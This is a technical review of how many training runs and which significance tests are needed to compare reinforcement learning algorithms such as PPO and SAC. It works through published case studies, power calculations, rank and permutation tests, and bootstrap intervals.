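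PPO and SAC trained on the same task with the same reward for 4 million environment steps, with five runs each. SAC succeeded in 78.6% of test episodes and PPO in 7.4%. Unlucky seeds are unlikely to explain this gap, because SAC's worst run succeeded in 69% of episodes and PPO's best in 14%. The p-value was 0.0079, the smallest the test can give with five runs per algorithm. On targets near the edge of the arms' reach, which the agents had not seen in training, SAC still succeeded in 68.6% of episodes and PPO in 2.6%.

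Measured by return, however, PPO was ahead, with 1,424 to SAC's 347. The formula rewards the agent at every step for being close to the targets and gives a single bonus of 300 for finishing, which ends the episode. PPO's agents learned to hover a few centimetres away and keep collecting the per-step reward. In about half of its test episodes, PPO brought both arms within 5 centimetres of their targets, but it rarely completed the final alignment. Success is the sensible measure for anyone who needs the robot to work, but the agents were trained on the reward, so PPO's low success rate does not mean that its agents simply failed to learn.

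Several other things differed between the algorithms:

| Setting | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers (units) | 512, 512 | 512, 512, 256 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Observations and rewards | normalized | raw |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, falling during training | 0.0003 |
| Samples per gradient step | 512 | 256 |

The number of parallel environments differed too. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu tuned both algorithms by hand and acknowledge that they did not give them equal search budgets.

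PPO and SAC shared a reward formula, but their different discount factors made finishing a much clearer choice over hovering for SAC. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks a reward by a fixed proportion for each step of delay, so a constant reward of $x$ per step is worth about $x/(1-\gamma)$. PPO's agents earned roughly 2.5 per step. By a calculation that is not in the paper, hovering indefinitely at that rate is worth about 250 under PPO's discount and 83 under SAC's, compared with a bonus of 300 for finishing at once. A more precise hover could earn up to about 3.9 per step under the reward formula, which would be worth 390 under PPO's discount, more than the bonus, but only 130 under SAC's.

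Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu tested this possibility and two others, using a single seed each time:

- **Discount.** They retrained PPO with SAC's factor of 0.97. It succeeded in 4% of episodes, compared with 10% for the same seed at 0.99.
- **Budget.** One PPO run levelled off at 15–22% after 16 million steps. Another configuration reached only 1% after 50 million.
- **Reward.** They replaced the formula with one that pays nothing for hovering. SAC fell from 84% to 54%, and PPO from 10% to zero.

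One run per control can't show that the discount or the training budget has no effect, since PPO's original five runs already ranged from 1% to 14%. But none of these changes brought PPO close to SAC's worst run, so it is unlikely that PPO's high discount, short training or incentive to hover explains most of the gap by itself.

SAC's success may still have depended on its lower discount, since Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu do not report a run of SAC with PPO's discount of 0.99. They also did not equalize the normalization, the networks or the tuning effort, and changes that did not help PPO individually might help it in combination. Their own explanation, that SAC benefits from reusing old data, also remains possible. The study is strong evidence that this SAC agent beats this PPO agent at this task, but much weaker evidence about the update rules. They warn against reading the result as a general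 weakness of PPO.

### PPO ahead on a solar farm

*Reinforcement learning-based dynamic cleaning scheduling framework for solar energy system* (An, 2026) reports the opposite ranking. The study trained PPO and SAC to decide each day whether to clean dusty solar panels in Abu Dhabi. Both cleaning and the electricity lost to dust cost money. The study tested ten combinations of electricity price and cleaning cost in a simulator with random weather, over the panels' 20-year life.

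PPO trained steadily, while SAC's scores fluctuated sharply. SAC did not beat the best fixed cleaning interval in any of the ten cases, so An dropped it before the final tests. In those tests, PPO cut costs by 1% to 13% in nine cases and raised them by 1% in the tenth.

An tuned both algorithms with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting to try and is more systematic than tuning by hand. The paper doesn't report how many settings An tried for each algorithm. PPO ended with a clip width of 0.012, far from the customary 0.2, whereas SAC's batch size and target-network rate were the same as those Haarnoja and colleagues had published. SAC's temperature stayed fixed at 0.2 throughout training, although SAC has had an automatic rule for adjusting it since 2018. An suggests that too much exploration may have hurt SAC and accepts that SAC's settings may not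 have been the best.

The networks and inputs also differed. PPO's networks had one hidden layer and SAC's had two, and only PPO's policy network received scaled inputs. The paper doesn't state the number of seeds. The same algorithm did better in all ten cases, but the cases share one simulator and one set of implementation choices, so they are not ten independent comparisons of the algorithms.

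Neither study refutes the other, because the tasks are so different. The space robot has eight continuous actions and no random disturbances, while the solar farm has a daily yes-or-no decision and unpredictable weather. According to An, the solar farm agent receives its reward only at the end of the 20 years. The two explanations of the replay buffer's role do conflict. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu credit it with preserving rare successes, while An suspects that old data misled SAC in a highly random environment. Both could be right about their own task. Varying only the buffer size would test its role more directly than comparing SAC with PPO, which differs from SAC in many other ways.

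### Rankings across many tasks

More runs on the space robot would give a more precise answer for that task but no information about solar panels. Researchers can test on many tasks instead, but Castro argues against relying on the average result, which most Atari studies use. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different selections of Atari games, with five runs per game, and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the selection. The best hyperparameters and the right length of training also vary from game to game, so an average mixes games in which an algorithm had suitable settings with games in which it didn't. Castro recommends analysing each game separately and asking why an algorithm does well in some and badly in others.

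Averages are still useful. Someone choosing a default algorithm for a range of future tasks needs to know how it performs across that range, and with only a list of separate results, they would have to average them informally. Averages also make better use of limited computing time. Patterson and colleagues point out that a researcher can treat a collection of related environments as one large environment, with fewer runs in each but many in total. In Hundal and colleagues' comparison of PPO implementations, five runs per game added up to 280 runs for each implementation, enough to separate the good ones clearly from the poor ones. The same averages did not show how the good ones differed in individual games.

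Castro's evidence counts most heavily against averages over a convenient selection of tasks, especially one the researcher chose after seeing some results. Researchers can answer much of that objection by choosing tasks in advance to represent the ones that matter to the intended user. They can answer more of it by publishing every task's score alongside the average, because readers can then see whether an algorithm's lead is general or comes from a few tasks, and can calculate the average for the tasks they care about.

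## How many training runs a comparison needs

Even when PPO and SAC share an environment, a tuning budget and a code library, one can score higher than the other by chance, because scores vary from run to run. The number of runs needed to distinguish a real difference from chance depends mainly on how much the scores vary and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

### Two groups of runs from one algorithm

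*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* split ten runs of TRPO, PPO's predecessor, on the simulated robot HalfCheetah into two groups of five. The caption under the two groups' learning curves gives t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. These numbers do not fit a t-test on the ten final scores, because t = −9.09 would then give a p-value of about 0.00002. The caption describes the test as an average "across entire training distribution", which suggests that the researchers tested many points along the curves and averaged the results. Successive points on a curve come from the same five agents, so they are not independent, and an average of p-values is not a p-value.

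The paper's supplement does use one number per run in its tests between different algorithms. On HalfCheetah, ACKTR, a relative of TRPO, averaged 3,888 and PPO averaged 3,043. The p-value for this 28% lead was 0.448, which is correct for t = 0.80 with five runs per algorithm.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a cleaner example of a false difference. They trained two groups of five agents on HalfCheetah, using the same implementation of DDPG for both, and scored each run by its average over the last 100 test episodes. A t-test gave p = 0.031, which was a false positive because the null hypothesis was true. A valid test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive in 5% of such comparisons. Both examples show how convincing the error can look on a graph, but not how often small studies go wrong.

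Small numbers of runs were normal when *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* was written. Of seven earlier papers it lists, five used between three and nine runs, and the other two averaged only their best few. Picking the best runs is worse than having few of them, because it inflates the average. If scores are normally distributed, averaging the best two of five runs raises the mean by about 0.8 standard deviations.

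### Why test episodes cannot replace runs

An algorithm's average score contains luck from training and luck from testing. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation between the true average scores of separately trained agents, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation between test episodes of one agent. With $n$ runs and $m$ test episodes per run, the standard error of the algorithm's mean is

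$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{n\,m}}$$

Extra episodes shrink only the second term. The table uses invented spreads of 25 points between Pendulum agents and 100 points between episodes.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 6.0 |

A hundred times as many episodes lowers the standard error by 7%, while twice as many runs lowers it by 29%.

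In the drone study, Ewers and colleagues trained a larger version of their SAC autoencoder agent and compared it with the large frame-stacking SAC agent from their previous paper. Over more than 2,000 generated paths per agent, the new agent had a mean probability efficiency of 0.200 (standard deviation 0.057) and the old one 0.196 (0.047). They report p = 0.0151. A t-test using the published means and standard deviations, with 2,000 paths per agent, gives about 0.016, so they almost certainly counted each path, or episode, as a separate sample.

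Ewers and colleagues write that a p-value of 0.0151 is "above the threshold of 0.05" and conclude that the difference is meaningful. The value is below 0.05, so the result is significant and "above" is a slip. The more serious problem is that the test applies only to the paths that these two trained agents would fly on new random maps. The result is useful to someone choosing between the two agents, although the gap is only 2% of the score. It can't be generalized to the agents that another round of training would produce.

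Ewers and colleagues appear to have trained only one large agent of each kind. Their smaller PPO autoencoder agent, which they single out as stable, had a standard deviation of 0.0067 in maximum probability efficiency across runs. If large agents vary by the same amount in mean efficiency, two runs of the same method would differ by 0.004 or more about two thirds of the time. Repeating the training was hardly practical. The new agent took 21 days to train and the old one 90, so five runs of each, one after another, would have taken a year and a half.

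The same distinction applies when the agent is a language model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests models on 200 questions after reinforcement learning but treats each training run as the unit of analysis, because the questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds".

More runs do not, however, remove the luck involved in choosing test maps. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared an LSTM with a fully connected network in small grid worlds and tested every agent on the same 64 maps, so an unrepresentative set would bias all the runs. Estimating the gap between the networks to within 5 percentage points required 21 runs for those particular maps, but 178 for maps in general. No number of runs was enough to estimate the fully connected network's own success rate on new maps that precisely, and only more maps would help. The drone study avoids this problem by drawing a new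 map for every episode.

### Runs needed to detect a given difference

Suppose the scores of single PPO and SAC runs have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, SAC's true advantage is $\delta$, and each algorithm gets $n$ runs. The standard error of the difference in means is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the 0.05 level, a result is significant if the observed difference exceeds about 1.96 standard errors in either direction.

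The observed difference varies around $\delta$. If $\delta$ sat exactly at the 1.96 threshold, the observed difference would exceed it only half the time, giving a power of 50%. For 80% power, $\delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. So

$$\delta=(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

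where $\alpha$ is the significance level, $1-\beta$ is the power, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Writing $d=\delta/\sigma$ for the difference in standard deviations and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs you need. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning of language models, where scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 44, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99.

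The formula gives too few runs when $n$ is small because it assumes $\sigma$ is known. A t-test estimates $\sigma$ from the same few runs, so it requires a larger gap to account for the added uncertainty. With five runs per algorithm, the threshold is 2.31 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96, and with three it is 2.78. For a difference of two standard deviations, the formula gives four runs per algorithm, but a t-test with that many runs has a power of only about two thirds.

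The next table gives the smallest difference detectable with 80% power for each number of runs. The last column converts the t-test's values into points for the Pendulum example with ten invented scores, where the scores of single runs had a standard deviation of about 27.

| Runs per algorithm | $d$ by the simple formula | $d$ for a t-test | Pendulum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.29 | 3.07 | 82 |
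| 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 54 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 35 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 24 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13 |

SAC's 20-point lead in that example is 0.75 standard deviations. Detecting a true lead of that size with 80% power would take 29 runs per algorithm, and the researcher had five. All these figures assume normally distributed scores, equal spreads and equal group sizes. With unequal groups, the smaller group limits the precision, so comparing 5 runs with 13 is about as precise as comparing 7 with 7.

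In the drone study's per-agent results for frame-stacking agents, PPO with the convolutional network led SAC with the LSTM by 0.018, with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.017. If these were the true values, the effect size $d$ would be about 1. By a calculation that is not in the paper, a t-test would then need 17 runs per agent for 80% power and would have about 29% power with five. Testing whether the gap between algorithms changes with the architecture would take even more runs.

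*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes a case in which extra runs changed the result. In one noisy environment, a test on five runs per method found no significant difference between a new method and its rivals. With fifteen runs, the new method differed from each of its four rivals at p < 0.002. To see why the first test might have missed the difference, the researchers simulated experiments using the spread of the original runs, assuming that the rivals' scores were 1.5 times the new method's. The power was 33% with five runs, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. Even these values may be a little optimistic, since resampling five observed scores can never produce a score more extreme than those five.

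### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The formula needs a value for $\sigma$, which the researcher usually gets from a pilot, a small preliminary set of runs. In one example, Colas and colleagues compare two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that adds noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network weights. Five pilot runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The p-value was 0.1.

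They then calculated how often a test would miss a true difference of 1,382 points, the difference measured in the pilot. The test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs per version and 19% of the time with ten. They trained ten runs of each version, and this time the difference was significant.

Their calculation is for a one-sided test, which checks for a lead in only one chosen direction and so requires less evidence. With the usual two-sided test and the same figures, the chance of missing a real difference would be nearly two thirds with five runs and nearly one third with ten. Reaching 80% power would take about 13 runs per version.

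Using the pilot's gap as the target is also risky. The standard error of that 1,382-point gap was about 745, so the true difference could easily have been half as large, and detecting it would then take four times as many runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using the pilot only to estimate the spread and setting the target to the smallest improvement the researcher would care about. That choice requires a judgment about the task, such as how much search efficiency would justify switching a rescue team to a different agent.

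Estimates of the spread are noisy too. Colas and colleagues found that the standard deviation of five normally distributed values comes out about 6% too low on average, and that an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. They give an example with a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations. A researcher with the correct spread would plan 17 runs per algorithm, while one whose pilot gave a spread 40% too low would plan seven. Seven runs would have a power of slightly under 50%, and the researcher would believe it was 80%. (These figures are again for a one-sided test. A two-sided test would need 21 runs.)

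A larger pilot improves the estimate of the standard deviation only slowly. If scores are normally distributed, five runs give a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the comparison could need about eight times as many runs as calculated. With twenty pilot runs, the interval narrows to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate, and the comparison could still need about twice as many runs as calculated.

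Colas and colleagues therefore advise at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation prescribes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests a pilot of about ten. Twenty is safer, but many finished studies use only five runs, so a researcher who completes a pilot that large has already done much of the experiment. A researcher who can't do that many runs can take an estimate of the spread from earlier work on the same task, or plan for a spread well above the pilot's estimate. The researcher can also add runs in stages, provided the rules for doing so are fixed beforehand.

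### Runs that either succeed or fail

The calculations so far assume that scores cluster around their mean. In some tasks, an agent either finds the solution or learns almost nothing, so the scores form two separate groups.

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions that scored best. One of their tasks was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A successful agent scores about −130, and one that never reaches the top scores exactly −200. One rewritten version of DQN averaged −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten.

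Eight of the ten runs succeeded, with scores between −154 and −121 and an average of −131, and two failed. The earlier set of three had happened to include two failures. If the true failure rate is 20% and a successful run scores −131, three runs can give four different results:

| Failures among three runs | Probability | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −131 |
| 1 | 38% | −154 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
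| 3 | 1% | −200 |

About half of all three-run experiments would contain no failures, making the program look completely reliable. The standard deviation in those experiments would also be small, so a power calculation based on it would give a very small number of runs. With ten runs, 11% of experiments would still contain no failures. If two of the ten runs failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would be about 3% to 56%.

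Li and colleagues responded by using ten runs for this task and reporting the success rate next to the mean. This was sensible because no single run scored close to the average of −200 and −131, and users would want to know how often training fails. Ten runs were also more than enough for their main claim about MountainCar. The original DQN failed in all ten, and a change from no successes to eight is far too large to attribute to random seeds.

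The results on their robot-arm tasks, with three runs each, are less certain. On a peg-insertion task, the mean return rose 167%, from 1,152 to 3,076. The original program succeeded in one of three runs and the rewritten one in two of three, and this additional success accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. On a pick-and-place task, the rewritten program's three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The mean is 141 times the original program's, but all of the gain comes from one run. Li and colleagues write that such results show a solution "that sometimes trains" instead of a stable improvement.

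Comparing success rates takes many runs, because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a score. It takes about 80 runs per algorithm to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 60% one with 80% power. *Memory or a Clock?* would need 93 runs per network to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in the share of runs that learned the task within a fixed budget, and 369 to detect a gap of 5 points.

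### Whether a few runs can be enough

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that reliable rankings usually require more runs than researchers can feasibly do. They ran each of eight algorithms in each of 14 classic small environments about 334,000 times, some 37 million runs in total, and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 artificial experiments from these runs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm-environment pair. For each experiment, they computed 95% confidence intervals for the algorithms' overall scores and counted how often the intervals missed the true scores.

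The intervals came from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs many times to see how much the average varies. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not trust these intervals with fewer than 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment. The threshold depended on how they weighted the environments. Under one scheme, 10 runs were enough for valid intervals, but only because the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. Even with 100 runs and equal weights, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

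The figure of 100 runs applies to one kind of interval and is not a general minimum. Jordan and colleagues also corrected for 112 algorithm–environment pairs, which puts the ends of each interval far into the tails of the resampled averages, where small samples are a poor guide. Other methods behave differently on a handful of runs. Ranking eight algorithms is also harder than comparing two.

Large differences take far fewer runs to detect, as Jordan and colleagues accept. They found it easier to identify the best of three algorithms when the scores were well separated than when they were similar. In the space robot study, SAC led by more than nine times the standard deviation of its runs, so five runs of each algorithm were enough to establish the lead.

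Using more tasks also helps. Jordan and colleagues found less uncertainty about overall scores with 14 tasks than with five. If runs vary equally on every task, five runs on each of 14 tasks give 70 runs per algorithm, enough to detect an average difference of about half a standard deviation. Five runs on one task are enough to detect only a difference of two standard deviations. The added precision applies only to the average across tasks.

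Some researchers see little benefit in going far beyond five runs. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, includes a test with 20 runs on each of eight tasks. The average relative width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, after which each additional run narrowed it only slightly on most tasks. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. The main experiments in *CRAX* use ten runs, which left intervals of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Whether another run is worthwhile therefore depends on the size of the difference between the algorithms. An interval of 22% is narrow enough to confirm that one algorithm scores twice as high as another, but far too wide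 to confirm a 5% improvement.

Machine time limits how many runs are practical. In the drone study, seven shared-architecture agents trained without constant crashes, and one run of each took about 11 days in total. On one machine, one run at a time, 17 runs of each would take about six months and 100 of each about three years. Jordan and colleagues recommend that researchers who lack the compute for a reliable ranking make weaker claims about it and spend more of their effort on targeted experiments that test why an algorithm works. A researcher who can do only ten runs per agent can also state before training that the comparison will reliably detect only gaps of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

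## Significance tests and intervals on five or ten runs

With five runs per algorithm, the choice of test can decide whether the result is significant. Four common procedures give conflicting results on the new set of invented Pendulum scores below. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Scores of the five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −130, −155, −175, −185, −205 | −170 | 28.7 |
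| SAC | −110, −120, −140, −145, −160 | −135 | 20.0 |

SAC leads by 35 points.

### Four procedures on the same ten scores

Welch's t-test divides the difference in means by its standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal:

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_S-\bar{x}_P}{\sqrt{\frac{s_S^2}{n_S}+\frac{s_P^2}{n_P}}},\qquad \nu=\frac{\left(\frac{s_S^2}{n_S}+\frac{s_P^2}{n_P}\right)^2}{\frac{(s_S^2/n_S)^2}{n_S-1}+\frac{(s_P^2/n_P)^2}{n_P-1}}$$

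$\bar{x}$, $s$ and $n$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of runs for SAC ($S$) and PPO ($P$). The null hypothesis is that the two true means are equal. The test assumes independent runs and roughly normal scores, but unlike the ordinary t-test, it does not assume that the algorithms have the same spread. The degrees of freedom, $\nu$, set how heavy the tails of the t distribution are, and fewer runs mean heavier tails. Here the standard error is $\sqrt{400/5+825/5}$, or 15.7, so $t$ is 2.24. With 7.1 degrees of freedom, p = 0.060, and the 95% interval for SAC's lead runs from −2 to 72 points.

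The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. SAC has the better score in 21 of the 25 possible pairings of a SAC run with a PPO run. If both algorithms have the same distribution of scores, which is the null hypothesis, then all 252 ways of assigning five of the ten ranks to SAC are equally likely. SAC has the better score in at least 21 pairs in 12 of these assignments and in at most four pairs in another 12, so the two-sided p-value is 24/252 = 0.095. The test requires independent runs but not normally distributed scores. Interpreting a significant result as a difference in medians also requires assuming that the two distributions have the same shape and spread.

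The algorithm with the better ranks can have the worse mean. If SAC scored about −120 in four runs out of five and −1,000 in the fifth, it would usually beat a PPO that always scored about −150, but SAC's mean would be lower, at about −296.

A permutation test keeps the ten actual scores and reassigns the labels "PPO" and "SAC" to them in all 252 possible ways, calculating the difference in means each time. In 18 of them the difference is at least 35 points in either direction, so p = 18/252 = 0.071. The null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probability of any result. Equal means do not guarantee exchangeability, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out for the paired version of the test. If SAC had the same mean as PPO but varied much more, the labels would not be exchangeable.

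The bootstrap draws five scores at random, with replacement, from the five SAC scores and does the same for PPO. It records the difference in means and repeats this thousands of times. The percentile interval spans the middle 95% of these differences, here about 7 to 62 points. A bootstrap test rejects the null hypothesis of equal means when this interval excludes zero, as it does here. The procedure assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but it does assume that five scores represent the full range of possible runs reasonably well.

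| Procedure | Result | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | p = 0.060 | No |
| Mann–Whitney test | p = 0.095 | No |
| Permutation test | p = 0.071 | No |
| Bootstrap interval | 7 to 62 | Yes |

The bootstrap interval is only about three quarters as wide as Welch's, but its narrowness is not extra evidence of a difference. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains two reasons for it. Resampling makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is 0.89 for five runs. The percentile interval also extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, as if the spread were known exactly, whereas Welch's test uses 2.36 for these data.

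The same disagreement occurred in the 2018 pilot study by Colas and colleagues, where the bootstrap interval excluded zero but Welch's test was not significant. In the larger experiment that followed, both methods showed a significant difference, so the bootstrap result from the pilot was probably right. However, one case is not enough to estimate how often such results are wrong.

### The smallest p-value a test can give

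An exact rank or permutation test can produce only certain p-values, because there are only so many ways to assign the labels. The strongest possible result is complete separation, in which every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. Exactly two assignments are that extreme, one in each direction. With $n$ runs per algorithm, the smallest two-sided p-value is therefore

$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

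where $\binom{2n}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ of the $2n$ runs.

| Runs per algorithm | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |

With three runs each, these tests can never reach 0.05, however large the difference. The p = 0.0079 that Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu report for their space robot is the smallest value the tests can give with five runs each. Welch's test can give an arbitrarily small p-value if the difference is large enough, but with three runs each that p-value depends heavily on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed, and three scores are too few to check it.

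A one-sided test halves the minimum p-value, because it counts only one of the two extreme assignments. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a study of safer driving for a simulated racing car, reports these limits. With three runs per method, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With five runs of the new method and three of a rival, it is 1/56, or 0.018. The new method led two rivals by 18.5 and 39.7 points in return, and both comparisons gave p = 0.018 because every run of the new method scored higher than every run of the rival. Once the p-value is at its minimum, a larger difference cannot lower it, so a reader needs the scores as well.

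Pairing the runs changes the minimum p-value again. In a two-sided paired permutation test, the two labels within each pair can swap, so seven pairs give $2^7$, or 128, arrangements and a minimum p-value of 2/128, or about 0.016. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) compares methods on seven matched seeds and reports exact two-sided p-values, one of which equals this minimum. With five pairs, the minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test can never be significant at 0.05.

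Pairing is useful when some of the same chance factors affect both runs in a pair, for instance when the seed selects the same training tasks for both. Using the same seed number is usually not enough for PPO and SAC, because they use their random numbers differently. Even two runs of one algorithm with the same seed may not be alike. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained an Atari agent twice with each of 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. They attribute this to graphics processors, which do not always do calculations in the same order.

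### False positives and power in simulations

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how these procedures perform on simulated data, where the true averages are known. They drew thousands of experiments from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions and tested each at the 0.05 level. They counted false positives in experiments where the two true averages were equal, and measured power in those where the averages differed.

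The next table gives the power for normal scores with equal spreads and a true difference of one standard deviation.

| Runs per algorithm | Welch | Mann–Whitney | Permutation | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 0% | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 27% | 21% | 30% | 46% |
| 10 | 55% | 51% | 56% | 65% |
| 20 | 86% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

On small samples, the bootstrap detects more differences than other tests because its confidence interval is too narrow. For normally distributed scores, this gives a false-positive rate of about 12% with five runs per algorithm, 8% with ten and 6% with twenty. These rates are approximate and do not come from the 2018 paper by Colas and colleagues, who measured the rate on real scores. They repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of a single version of DDPG and tested the difference. With fewer than ten runs per group, the false-positive rate was about 10% for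 the bootstrap and slightly above 5% for Welch's test.

The permutation column also shows p < 0.05 in 25% of experiments with three runs per algorithm, which is impossible for an exact permutation test. The rate was even higher with two runs, where the smallest exact p-value is 0.33. The code apparently didn't count relabellings that exactly matched the observed difference as equally extreme, so it would give p = 0 when every run of one algorithm beat every run of the other. Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but the problem seems to lie more in their code than in the method. An exact test that counts ties correctly keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% if the labels are exchangeable.

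Their results for unusual distributions are more helpful, since reinforcement learning scores are often skewed or fall into two groups. When at least one distribution was skewed, Welch's test could give false positives in about 10% of experiments, even with many runs. With two-peaked distributions, the excess of false positives was smaller and occurred mainly below ten runs. The Mann–Whitney test did much worse when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, and its false positive rate rose with more runs. The simulated distributions had equal medians, but a score drawn from one can still beat a score drawn from the other more than half the time. The Mann–Whitney test detects that difference more easily with more data, so these results are false positives only if the researcher reads the test as a comparison of medians.

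Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test because it had fewer false positives than the alternatives and similar power. When the distributions may not be normal, they suggest a stricter significance level, such as 0.01. In a small experiment, this makes a real difference harder to detect. With five runs per algorithm and equal spreads, SAC's lead would have to exceed 3.36 estimated standard errors instead of 2.31. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the 2018 false-positive rates as a warning from one experiment, not as proof that one test is always best. That is fair for the exact percentages, but bootstrap intervals will also be too narrow at small $n$ in other data because of how the bootstrap works.

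Other tests can be reasonable with more runs. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), which compares ways for an agent to learn with an expert's help, uses the Mann–Whitney test on 50 or 100 runs per method. Some of these runs crash early, and SAC's scores on one task have several peaks. With that many runs, the test's smallest possible p-value is low enough to reach significance, but a significant result still concerns how often one method's runs beat another's, not the difference between their means.

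### SAC and TD3 with 192 runs each

Colas and colleagues also trained SAC and TD3, a successor to DDPG, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC's mean was higher by 0.93 standard deviations and its median by 0.80. They then drew small samples from these runs and estimated that detecting SAC's lead with 80% power takes 10 to 15 runs per algorithm for tests on means and 15 to 20 for tests on medians.

The two ranges are probably the wrong way round. In the table behind them, the column labelled as the ordinary t-test shows zero power at two and three runs. In all the paper's other tables, only the Mann–Whitney test has zero power at both sizes, because its smallest possible p-value is too large to be significant with so few runs. The column labels therefore seem to have shifted. With the labels corrected, Welch's test has a power of about 30% with five runs, 64% with ten, 78% with fifteen and 84%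 with twenty. This fits the standard power calculation, which gives about 19 runs for a difference of 0.93 standard deviations. A researcher who planned ten runs per algorithm based on the published range would miss SAC's lead more than a third of the time.

### Interquartile means over many tasks

Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals for studies with three to ten runs. Their recommendation differs from the advice above because they average over many tasks. Benchmark studies commonly report the mean or median of an algorithm's scores across tasks, but one exceptional task can dominate the mean, and the median can stay the same even if the algorithm scores zero on nearly half the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues propose the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest.

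In this invented example, an algorithm has two runs on each of four games. Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

| Game | Scores |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3 |
| B | 0.2, 0.8 |
| C | 0.4, 1.0 |
| D | 2.0, 6.0 |

The overall mean is 1.35, and most of it comes from the two scores on game D, 2.0 and 6.0. The interquartile mean excludes those two scores and the two lowest, 0.1 and 0.2. It averages the remaining 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, which gives 0.625. Doubling both scores on game D would raise the overall mean to 2.35 and leave the interquartile mean unchanged.

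A stratified bootstrap estimates how uncertain this figure is. It resamples each game's runs separately, with replacement, keeping the number of runs per game the same. One draw might give 0.3 and 0.3 for A, 0.2 and 0.8 for B, 0.4 and 0.4 for C, and 2.0 and 6.0 for D. The interquartile mean of these eight scores is 0.475. Repeating this thousands of times and taking percentiles of the resulting means gives an interval. Because every draw has the same mix of games, the interval reflects random variation between training runs but not the choice of games.

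The interquartile mean would be a poor summary where failed runs matter, because it discards the lowest quarter of runs. Two of Li and colleagues' ten MountainCar runs failed, and the interquartile mean would have excluded both, since a quarter of ten rounds down to two.

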